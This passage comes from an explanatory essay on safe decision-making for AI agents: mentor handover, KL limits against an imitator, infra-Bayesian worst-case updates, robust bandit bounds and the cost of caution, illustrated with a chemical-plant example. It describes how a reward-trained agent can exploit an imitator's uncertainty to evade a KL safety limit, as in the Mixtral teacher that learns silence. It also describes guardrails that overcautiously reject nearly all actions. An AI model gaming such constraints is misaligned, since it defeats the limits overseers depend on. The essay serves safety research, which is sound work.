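The protection also depends on how the event is defined. In the theorem, E is a set of histories that end in an action. Suppose the designers want protection against the event "a 51st injury has been recorded in the log". Once that injury is recorded, the next action completes E, whatever it is. Every policy then has a value of 0 under μ_E, so the agent hands over to the mentor, and the theorem is satisfied even though the people are already hurt. The agent has some reason to avoid the injuries beforehand, because μ_E predicts no reward after them, but it may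 accept a small chance of them for enough reward. A useful event would be the agent taking an action that is likely to injure more than 50 people.

This protection covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor once discharges chlorine into the river, the next positive reward refutes the model that predicted zero reward after a discharge, and the agent loses that protection. "A second discharge" is a new event with its own model, but the event takes longer to describe, so its model may have a lower prior weight.

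Finally, the performance results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* gives such a bound for a simpler design. Its agent maximises the average value over its models, not the worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the models also allow a large negative reward, −L. An agent that has learned to expect good rewards therefore risks a large loss for a small gain when it tries something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and at random times so that it can learn.

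As in the earlier theorem, the agent's own policy does not trigger a simple event before a mentor does. The new bound is tighter because it does not depend on the complexity of the environment. Over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows more slowly than T raised to any power above ⅔. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, the random handovers in the proof mean that a mentor still acts about 70% of the time around step one million and about a quarter of the time around step one billion.

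### Staying close to a trusted person

An agent can also avoid unspecified catastrophes by staying close to the behaviour of someone who would not cause them. Similarly, developers who train language models with rewards limit the trained model's KL divergence from a base model that imitates human text. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an action to the base model's, averaged over the actions the trained model chooses. If the trained model always takes an action that the base model takes one time in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9.

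*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this limit can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator, which predicts what a trusted person would do from records of what they did. The argument resembles the one about μ_E, but here the result is a problem for the designers. For every model of the person, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event E and then predicts that the person will pursue reward by any means. Records from before E fit both models equally well, so the imitator must give the second some probability. After E, the agent can switch to reward-seeking behaviour, and the switch counts against the limit only once, by a small amount if E and the reward function are simple to describe.

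More records hardly help, because as they accumulate, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral, a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The teacher could stay silent because, after the switch to silence had used up much of the budget, continuing used little more.

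With a budget of 10, the teacher was often silent too. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations would contain such a teacher, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from their imitator. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit an imitator's uncertainty about simple behaviour. It did not test whether plans that earn nearly the highest possible reward are simple, which must also be true for the wider argument to hold.

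Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a credible set of models of the person, built in the same way as Bengio and colleagues' set of theories. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. Suppose one model gives 0.5 to opening a valve and 0.5 to waiting, and another gives 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator opens the valve with probability 0.4, waits with probability 0.5, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.1.

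If the correct model is in the set, the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the person's own. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person, and it never takes an action that the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the cubes of the imitator's chances of asking have a finite sum, so the chance can exceed 10% only finitely many times. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble of ordinary models for high-stakes uses without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

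### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

All the agents above rely on posteriors over enormous sets of models. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead use a measure of similarity between situations. Each situation and action has a payoff, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only by asking the mentor what to do. The main assumption, called local generalisation, is that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The loss in payoff is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

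This assumption is not enough. Suppose an agent faces a million situations spread evenly along a line of length 1, with L = 1, and asks the mentor 1,000 times. The line is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has an average risk of 0.000025, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 1. Plaut and his co-authors prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is certain to avoid one.

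An agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent then follows what it has learned in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Both its rate of asking and its total extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero as the number of steps grows.

The agent never sees the payoffs, so they cannot affect what it does. So if each judge defines its own payoffs, the same agent meets the bound under every judge that satisfies local generalisation. This bound limits the extra risk under each judge, but unlike the bound derived from Cohen and Hutter's proof, it does not limit the any-judge risk.

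*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no way back from some of them. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's initial state. This is a stricter test than Cohen and Hutter's, which starts the mentor from the agent's current state. An agent stuck in a trap could pass their test because the mentor would be stuck there too.

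The shortfall in reward and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If we ignore constants and logarithms, each reaches 100,000 after a million steps when n = 2, and about 530,000 when n = 10. The method also needs an exact measure of how far a new situation is from earlier ones, but detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

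*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask. The agent can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or carry out an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. The policy is beneficial in one familiar situation, and its reward changes gradually with distance from that situation.

A cautious agent acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and abstains where the evidence already shows harm. If situations come independently from a fixed distribution, its average loss per step goes to zero. But if every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss goes to zero, because a single attempt might be ruinous and never trying might miss a reward at every step.

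The method also assumes that abstaining is safe. At the plant, abstaining would mean leaving the chlorine in the tank, which has a 0.025 risk of bursting.

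## How does an infra-Bayesian agent apply the worst case over time?

An infra-Bayesian agent tracks how well its plan would have done in situations that did not arise, and includes that value whenever it calculates the worst case. This lets it follow through on a plan that spreads risk across several judges, like the coin toss at the plant. An agent that considers only what can still happen would abandon such a plan halfway.

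### A plan that undoes itself

Suppose the plant's agent tosses its coin and gets heads, which means discharging the chlorine into the river. If it works out the worst case again before acting, it finds a risk of 0.04 for the river, as noted earlier, but only 0.025 for the tank. If the agent cannot toss again, it switches to the tank. It would also have switched after tails, because the stack has a risk of 0.04 under judge A. The agent therefore always uses the tank, and its worst-judge risk is 0.025 instead of 0.02. (If it could toss again, it would want to do so after every toss, and would never dispose of the chlorine.)

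Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. The best plan stops being the best once the agent has carried out part of it, even though the agent has learned nothing about which judge is right. A Bayesian who gives the judges equal weights does not have this problem, because the river's average risk is 0.02 both before and after the toss.

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) shows which worst-case agents avoid this problem under two conditions. First, if two plans are the same today and one will be at least as good tomorrow whatever happens, the agent must consider that plan at least as good today. Second, the agent's preferences must depend only on what can still happen. An agent that takes the worst case over a set of probability distributions meets both conditions exactly when the set is rectangular and the agent updates each distribution by Bayes' rule.

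An operator can make any set rectangular by enlarging it, but for judges this adds the hybrids described earlier, such as one that uses B after heads and A after tails. The coin toss has a risk of 0.04 under that hybrid, so the agent chooses the tank from the start. It no longer reverses its choice, but it still gives up the plan with a risk of 0.02.

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, shows how the added beliefs can contradict the original ones. An official must decide whether to approve a policy whose effect in a study population is equally likely to be −2 or 2. The effect at home is within 1 of that figure, and the official believes it is zero on average. Approving the policy regardless of the data therefore has an expected loss of 0. But if the official will see a signal that is right three times in four, and takes the worst case separately after each possible signal, the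 worst cases for approving average to a loss of 0.5. After bad news, the official assumes that the effects are large, and after good news that they are small, so the average effect is no longer zero.

Lim concludes that an agent should re-apply the worst case after each observation only if doing so introduces no new beliefs about the unknown quantity. The plant example meets this condition, since the hybrid makes each judge correct half the time, and an even mixture of A and B adds nothing to the original worst case. But the hybrid is still absurd in this example, because it requires the coin to land heads exactly when B is the correct judge.

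### Scales and offsets

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which keeps the original set and drops the requirement that only what can still happen matters. They presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under the names Diffractor and Vanessa. They were mainly concerned that the world is too complex for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe exactly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a partial description, such as "every other bit in this sequence is 0", which allows every probability distribution that fits it.

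Each member of the set has three parts: a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b. If f gives every history a value, then

value of f = λ · (average of f under μ) + b

The lower expectation of f is the smallest of these values across the set, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. At the start, every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, so the lower expectation is the ordinary worst case.

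After an observation, the agent removes from μ the histories the observation has ruled out. It multiplies the scale by the observation's probability under μ. It then adds to the offset the value its plan would have produced in the removed histories, weighted by their probability. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains that the offset represents the expected value in counterfactual situations, and the scale represents how likely the agent was to reach its present situation.

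The 2020 post illustrates the need for the offset with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and has no basis for assigning probabilities to them. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

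After tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in the first environment and makes no difference in the second. After heads, either answer could earn 0, so without offsets the two answers have the same worst case. Offsets add the expected reward from the tails branch, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" then gives a total expected reward of 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while saying "tails" gives 0.5 and 0.75. The agent says "tails" because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for "heads".

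### The update at the plant

For the plant, f is 1 if the year contains no catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of avoiding catastrophe. The coin lands heads with probability 0.5, so the scale is 0.5 for both judges. After tails, the agent would have used the stack, which avoids catastrophe with probability 0.96 under A and 1 under B. The offsets are therefore 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48 for A and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for B.

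| | Scale | Offset | Continue with the river | Switch to the tank | Switch to the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.9675 | 0.96 |
| Judge B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.9875 | 1 |
| Worst judge | | | 0.98 | 0.9675 | 0.96 |

Continuing with the river has the best worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan. Before the toss, the plan had a 0.98 probability of avoiding catastrophe.

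The agent then rescales the values so that a function that is always 0 has a lower expectation of 0, and one that is always 1 has a lower expectation of 1. Here it subtracts 0.48 and divides by 0.5. Both scales become 1, A's offset becomes 0, and B's offset becomes 0.04, which is all the agent has to remember about tails. The river now scores 1 and the tank 0.975. These scores are no longer probabilities, but the ranking is the same.

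The offsets depend on what the agent would have done after tails. If it had planned to use the tank in that case, both offsets would be 0.4875. After heads, the worst-case score would then be 0.9675 for the river and 0.975 for the tank, so the agent would use the tank. The update makes an agent follow through on a good plan, but the agent has to find that plan by comparing whole plans in advance.

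Kosoy acknowledges that an agent could also avoid inconsistency by choosing a complete policy at the start and following it without updating. The update instead lets the agent decide step by step and still act as it would have planned. The agent must still evaluate the branches that never happened, because the offsets are calculated from their values.

All this assumes a fair coin. Diffractor and Vanessa treat a random number generator as part of the environment, so it may be biased or insecure. If the operator knows only that the coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, the plan's worst-judge risk is 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024, still slightly lower than the tank's. If the coin might land on one side more than 62.5% of the time, the tank is better.

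### One loss and many judges

The infra-Bayesian framework evaluates a single function f under many distributions, whereas a judge set has many functions and may have only one distribution. The hidden verdict introduced earlier converts a judge set into the infra-Bayesian form, where f is 1 if the verdict is "no catastrophe" and 0 otherwise. The table above uses this construction.

Judges that share an environment always have equal scales, because no observation can distinguish them. When the environments differ, the scales reflect the evidence for each one. If an alarm has a probability of 0.5 in one environment and 0.1 in another, after the alarm the second environment's future counts for a fifth as much as the first's.

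A hypothesis can also describe the correct judge only in part. For example, it might specify that a year with more than 100 serious injuries is a catastrophe and that a year with no injuries and living fish is not, and leave all other years open. The worst judge that fits this description marks every year as a catastrophe unless the description says it isn't one. Under this very strict judge, the coin toss has a risk of 0.04, so the agent chooses the tank. The coin toss helps only if the operator can specify more about how plausible judges differ.

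A single function is also a poor substitute for a tolerance. Suppose f is the plant's reward minus a penalty M for a catastrophe. If M is below 100, the best policy is to always use the river, with a risk of 0.04 under B, and if M is above 100, the best policy is the even coin toss. No penalty makes the agent prefer the lottery that uses the river three times in four, which is the best policy for a tolerance of 0.03, though at exactly 100 it ties with the other two. An operator who wants the highest reward within a tolerance still needs a separate limit on risk, as in the linear program.

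### Where the worst case applies

An obvious objection is that an agent that assumes the worst must fear everything, including a stroke in the next few seconds, and so can never act. Kosoy replies that the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and has an ordinary prior over the hypotheses. If h is a hypothesis and w(h) its probability, then

value of π = sum over h of w(h) · [ min over μ in h of (average of f under μ and π) ]

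One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly. In Kosoy's informal summary, the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

Suppose the plant's agent gives probability 0.9 to a hypothesis under which the tank bursts with probability at most 0.025, and 0.1 to one that allows anything. The tank scores 0.9 × 0.975 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8775. The second hypothesis contributes 0 to every policy's score, so it does not affect the choice. If the agent had put everything that either hypothesis allows into one set, every policy would have scored 0.

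This reply works for strokes and tanks because the agent can learn about them from experience. It does not work for judges, because the agent never sees their verdicts, so it never stops guarding against an unlikely judge. The operator also has to put A and B in the same hypothesis for the agent to guard against both. If they were separate hypotheses with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the agent would average over them and use the river, like the Bayesian operator earlier.

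The order of averaging and taking the worst case also matters when the environment is uncertain. Suppose the wind blows from the west or the east all year, with equal probability. Under judge A, a policy has a risk of 0.04 if the wind is from the west and zero if it is from the east. Under judge B, these risks are reversed. If the agent has one hypothesis for each wind, with both judges in each, it picks the worst judge for each wind separately and calculates a risk of 0.04. But the correct judge does not depend on the wind, so the risk is 0.02 whichever judge is correct. The operator can avoid this error by averaging over the winds for each judge before taking the worst judge. This also saves computation. With two judges and 20 environments, the agent stores two distributions, while the other order can require 2²⁰, or about a million.

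### What the agent can learn

A class of hypotheses is learnable if a single agent can approach the right performance whichever of them is true. For infra-Bayesian agents, the right performance is the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. Over T rounds,

regret = T · (best guaranteed reward per round) − (expected total reward)

The class is learnable if regret divided by T goes to zero under every hypothesis. Suppose one option gives an average reward between 0.3 and 0.7, another gives between 0.4 and 0.8, and the averages can change every round. The best guaranteed average is 0.4, so an agent that averages 0.4 has no regret by this measure, even if the first option's average reward was 0.7 in every round.

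Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves an upper bound on this regret that grows roughly as √T. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an option, or arm, and sees the outcome. For example, a city sets its traffic lights each day. The expected number of leisure trips is constant but unknown, while the split between the beach and the cinema varies unpredictably, perhaps in response to the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split. The algorithm learns this total and eventually does as well as the best fixed setting would against the worst split.

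*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends such bounds to repeated tasks with several steps each. With a hundred times as many tasks, its bound grows tenfold, while an earlier one grew about 22-fold. The paper compares the agent with the best guarantee because comparing it with the best action in hindsight leads to losses that can grow exponentially with the length of a task. An agent with low regret still benefits from a friendly environment. If several hypotheses are true at once, it earns about as much as the best of their guarantees.

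These algorithms may take too long to run. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the first to run in polynomial time with regret of about √T, for problems in which the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball and linear equations determine which average outcomes are possible. The agent repeats one arm and tracks the average outcome. It also keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of the averages it expects. It picks the arm with the best worst case, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count as less of a threat.

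Once the average has moved far enough outside, given the number of rounds played, the agent enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with T. Kosoy and Pathak's first version had regret of about T^(2/3), which the model GPT-6 Astra improved to √T.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. The plant's possible records form such a list, so its problem is of this NP-hard type, although a small instance may still be easy. Kosoy and Pathak also describe a case in which finding the best arm is easy when the hypothesis is known, but learning is hard.

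*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies pure prediction by a learner that may give several answers at once. The learner is right if one of the answers is correct and the true hypothesis allows them all. The paper finds that the lowest number of mistakes the learner can guarantee over N rounds is always either constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors, depending on the class of hypotheses. In the last case, the learner may keep making mistakes at a steady rate.

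All the bandit bounds assume that the agent can calculate its reward from what it observes, so they don't cover a reward that depends on a hidden verdict. But the operator can apply every judge in a finite set to the year's record and give a reward of 1 only if none of them marks it as a catastrophe. That reward is observable, so the bounds can apply to the any-judge risk, with each year as one round; they still don't apply to the worst-judge risk.

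Even then, the agent learns partly by having catastrophes. If we ignore constants, regret of √T means an average extra risk of 1/√T per year, which falls to 0.01 after 10,000 years. The agent must also be able to start again after each catastrophe. In Kosoy's discussion of learning in environments with states, the standard condition is that the agent can always get from any state to any other. A catastrophe that destroys the plant violates this condition. The bounds are therefore more useful for training in a simulator than for live operation, where an agent needs a mentor or a safe way to abstain.

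### Rules other than the worst case

Kosoy has also asked whether other decision rules would be learnable. A rule that scores each policy by t times its best case plus (1 − t) times its worst case is learnable for any fixed t between 0 and 1. Rules that give a policy a higher score when more possibilities are open also seem to be learnable, but they amount to assuming that those possibilities will resolve in the agent's favor. A rule that adds two worst cases, each for a different reward function, is not learnable in general. An agent would be using such a rule if it calculated its guaranteed output and its guaranteed safety separately and then added them.

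Whether any other learnable rules exist is an open problem. Kosoy thinks that if there are none, this would be a new argument for the worst case, separate from those based on axioms about preferences. The argument would be incomplete, because learnability does not determine t, the weight on the best case. At the plant, the river has a best case of 1 and a worst case of 0.96, so it scores 0.96 + 0.04t. The coin toss scores 0.98 whatever t is. If t is above ½, the agent uses the river and accepts a risk of 0.04 under judge B.

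### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. A full set of scaled and offset distributions is infinite, but only its corners can determine the worst case, so the program stores only the corners. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners and the list stays finite.

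The program averages hypotheses if they have probabilities, and otherwise pools them in one set and takes the worst case. An operator can nest these operations in either order, so the program's beliefs can have the structure the plant needs, with judges on the outside and environments on the inside. At each step, the agent calculates the lower expectation of every policy on a finite list, samples an action from the best policy, observes the outcome, and updates and rescales its beliefs.

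When the set contains only one distribution, there is no worst case to take, and in four such tests the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one. Aryal and colleagues then gave it the two options described above, where the first has an average reward between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. It always chose the second. Compared with an agent that knows the current averages, it can lose at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round, while an agent that always chose the first could lose 0.5. This is a weak test of the new method because, as the paper points out, a Bayesian who considered all the allowed averages equally likely would also choose the second option. The agent also never switches, even if the first option keeps giving higher rewards, because an adversary could be luring it.

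In another experiment, the agent learned which of two options gave more reward but remained permanently uncertain whether that option carried a rare, catastrophic loss.

The program handles only finite lists of outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and decisions that do not change the state of the environment. Its regret against an agent that knows the true environment still grows linearly with the number of rounds. Aryal and colleagues leave planning over several steps to future work, but the plan at the plant has two steps, the coin toss and the disposal of the chlorine.

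## How much does this caution cost?

An operator who requires safety under every judge gives up any extra reward available from a policy that only has to be safe under the correct one. At the plant, this is at most a fifth of the reward. In experiments, simple learning agents that planned for the worst case lost almost nothing when danger was common, but nearly all of the possible gain when danger was rare.

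### The cost at the plant

Let R(S) be the highest expected reward of any policy whose risk is at most δ under every judge in a set S. If J is the correct judge, the cost of using the whole set is

cost = R(J alone) − R(all the judges in the set)

| δ | Best reward under A alone | Best reward under B alone | Best reward under both | Cost if A is correct | Cost if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
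| 0.02 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With δ = 0.02, judge A permits choosing the river every time, while the best policy under B is the even coin toss. A also permits the coin toss, so adding A doesn't change the best policy for an operator who already uses B. The loss from requiring both judges is 2 if A is correct and 0 if B is, and the operator doesn't know which is correct.

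The cost can't be negative if the correct judge is in the set, because every policy that satisfies the whole set also satisfies that judge. But if B is correct and the operator uses only A, the formula gives a negative cost, 8 − 10 = −2, because the river breaks B's limit and earns more than any policy B permits.

The formula measures only reward. If A is correct, adding B also makes the plant more dangerous. The river never injures anyone, but the coin toss protects the fish partly by exposing the people who live near the stack, and it injures people in 2% of years.

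### What a looser tolerance buys

For tolerances from 0.02 to 0.04, the best policy that satisfies both judges uses the river with probability δ/0.04 and the stack otherwise. Its reward is

10 · δ/0.04 + 6 · (1 − δ/0.04) = 6 + 100δ

so each extra percentage point of tolerance buys one unit of reward. Above 0.04 there is nothing left to buy, because the operator can already use the river every time.

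Economists call this rate a shadow price. It is how much the best reward rises per unit that a constraint is loosened. The linear program has one shadow price for each judge, and the solver returns them along with the policy. At δ = 0.03, B's shadow price is 100 and A's is 0. B's limit is binding because the policy's risk under B is exactly 0.03. Its risk under A is only 0.01, so raising A's limit alone would change nothing.

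We can also measure the reward given up for each catastrophe prevented. Replacing the river with the coin toss gives up 2 units a year and, if B is correct, prevents 0.02 catastrophes a year. That is 100 units per catastrophe, or ten years of the plant's highest reward. It is also the penalty at which the agent in the previous section was indifferent between the river and the coin toss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes methods that use such penalties to turn a problem with constraints into one without them, though they add one variable per constraint.

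A shadow price applies only over a range of tolerances. In a linear program it never falls as the tolerance tightens, so tightening by a given amount sacrifices the least value at the start. At the plant, the shadow price is 0 for tolerances above 0.04 and 100 between 0.04 and 0.02. No policy passes below 0.02.

When an agent is too complex for a linear program, an operator can estimate a similar rate from tests. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) divides the percentage fall in an algorithm's safety costs by the percentage fall in its reward. Replacing the river with the coin toss halves the risk under B and lowers the reward by 20%, which gives a ratio of 2.5. The paper also computes a pessimistic version from the means and standard deviations, which scores algorithms with erratic results lower. With several judges, the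 operator would need a ratio for each. Replacing the river with the coin toss has no ratio under A, because the risk rises from 0.

### Costs that come from the method

Some of the reward that seems lost to caution may be lost because of how the operator calculates risk. Suppose δ = 0.03 and the operator uses the stepwise method, which picks a separate worst judge for each action. The river and the stack are then each assigned a risk of 0.04, and the tank 0.025. The best policy that passes uses the tank two-thirds of the time and the river otherwise, for a reward of 5.33. If A is correct, the operator loses 4.67 units of reward, 1 from including B and 3.67 from using the stepwise method.

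An operator who deliberately limits the any-judge risk to 0.03 gets the same policy and the same reward. In that case, giving up the 3.67 units of reward protects against a correct judge that combines parts of A and B.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that hard safety limits can become overly conservative or even impossible to satisfy. It describes finding the cause as a major practical challenge, because the problem may come from the mathematical certificate used to prove safety, the division of a continuous space into cells, or approximation error.

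### A trap that may not be there

Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward their infra-Bayesian agent loses by being cautious in a game with two options. One option gives 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. Each run is set in either a safe world or a risky one. In a risky world, the 0.7 option is a trap that occasionally gives −1,000. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 choices and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent picks the trap.

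The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which option was better, but took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents also assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. The greedy ones always picked the option with the highest expected reward. Regret here is how much less reward an agent earns than one that knows the true world.

| Chance that a world is risky | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
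|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In the mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the correct prior, without needing that prior. The Bayesian with the badly wrong prior did about as badly as an agent that took no precautions. Picking the trap 100 times leads to at least one catastrophe in 63% of runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. With the wrong prior, this lowered the catastrophe rate only to 64.5%.

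In the mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent earned about 30 out of a possible 70. Picking the worse option loses 0.4 each time, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent picked it 99 times out of 100. Its caution avoided a catastrophe rate of 0.015, but that figure is uncertain. All the reported rates are multiples of 0.005, which suggests 200 runs per setting, so the difference may be three catastrophes against none.

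The better option gains 0.4 per choice in a safe world and loses 9.6 on average in a risky one, so it comes out ahead on average if the probability of a risky world is below 4%. The experiment tested 1% and 99%, which are far from that threshold on either side. If −1,000 is a fair measure of how bad the catastrophe is, an operator who is confident that the probability is below 4% has no reason to plan for the worst case, even without an exact figure. Planning for the worst case is useful to an operator who can't tell whether the probability is above or below 4%.

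The agent in this game is uncertain about the world, and a single reward of −1,000 proves to a Bayesian agent that the world is risky. No observation can prove which judge is right. A Bayesian agent that gave judge A a weight of 0.99 would keep discharging chlorine after the fish had died, so a wrong prior could do more lasting damage with judges than it did in the game. The size of the loss in the safe worlds also doesn't carry over to judges, because it depends on how good the cautious alternative is. The game's cautious option earns less than half as much as the better one, while the coin toss at the plant earns 80% as much as the river.

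### A machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested their credible set of theories as a guardrail, a check that can forbid an agent's actions. The agent plays a machine with ten arms and knows which of ten features each arm has. A hidden list determines which features add 1 to an arm's average reward. Rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely and learns from the rewards it gets.

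The machine explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average reward one would expect from the best arm. The arms that give the highest rewards are therefore the most dangerous, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Each rejects an arm if its estimate of the probability of an explosion is above a limit C, but they use different estimates:

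- the highest prediction of any theory in the credible set
- the prediction of the one theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm
- the average prediction of all the theories, weighted by their posteriors
- the true probability, which no real operator would know

When α was close to 0, the credible set kept many theories, and the credible-set guardrail rejected almost every arm, even when C was large. Few episodes ended in explosions, but the agent earned little reward. The single-theory guardrail was similarly cautious. When α was close to 1, the credible-set guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. Allowing more arms raised the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the agent earned less at the highest values of α than at slightly lower ones, because episodes ended too early.

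With middling values of α, the guardrail behaved much like ordinary Bayesian averaging and had no clear advantage over it, sometimes earning more reward with fewer explosions and sometimes the reverse. But the test favours averaging, because the hidden list was drawn from the same distribution the agent used as its prior. Aryal and colleagues likewise found that using the worst case did no better than a greedy Bayesian agent when that agent's prior was correct, but did much better when the prior was wrong.

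Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the formal guarantee with a failure chance of 0.05 requires an α below about 0.00005, which is probably small enough to block nearly everything. In practice, guardrails with larger values of α overestimated the harm far more often than the bound requires, but mostly for the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. An operator who chose α by the guardrail's overall error rate could therefore lose protection on the most dangerous arms.

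Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. α is also a cruder control when judges share an environment, because data never move a judge in or out of the set. If A has a weight of 0.7 and B has 0.3, the set includes B only when α is at most 0.3. With δ = 0.02, the best reward jumps from 8 to 10 as α rises past 0.3.

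### Limiting the worst case

Caution sometimes lowers the average return very little. García and Fernández describe a learning rule that Heger proposed in 1994, in which the estimated value of an action can fall but never rise, so it settles at the worst return. In Heger's example, leaving aside a small term common to all the figures, one policy averages 311 but may return only 44, while another always returns 310. Choosing the second lowers the average return by 1 and raises the worst return by 266.

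In 2003 Gaskett tested Heger's rule in a simulated world with a cliff and random outcomes, and found that extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. He proposed a compromise that values the next step as a weighted average of the best and worst actions. With equal weights, the agent was as pessimistic as Heger's but sometimes reached its goal, which Heger's did not.

Heger's rule considers the worst outcome that chance could produce, however improbable. If a catastrophe under either judge counts, the rule would treat all three ways of disposing of the chlorine as certain catastrophes. Using a judge set is less cautious, because it averages over chance and takes the worst case only over judges.

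Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, who study optimisation under uncertainty, proposed a different compromise, which is to limit how many uncertain quantities can take their worst values at once. Bertsimas (2011) describes such a limit as a budget of uncertainty, which lets a designer choose the trade-off between robustness and performance. Suppose the plant has ten valves, each of which normally leaks 1 kilogram a year and at worst leaks 3. The full worst case is 30 kilograms a year. With a budget of two bad valves, it is 8 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 14 kilograms. If each valve independently has a 5% chance of being bad in a given year, at most two are bad in about 98.8% of years, so the operator can more than halve the planned leakage and still be covered in those years.

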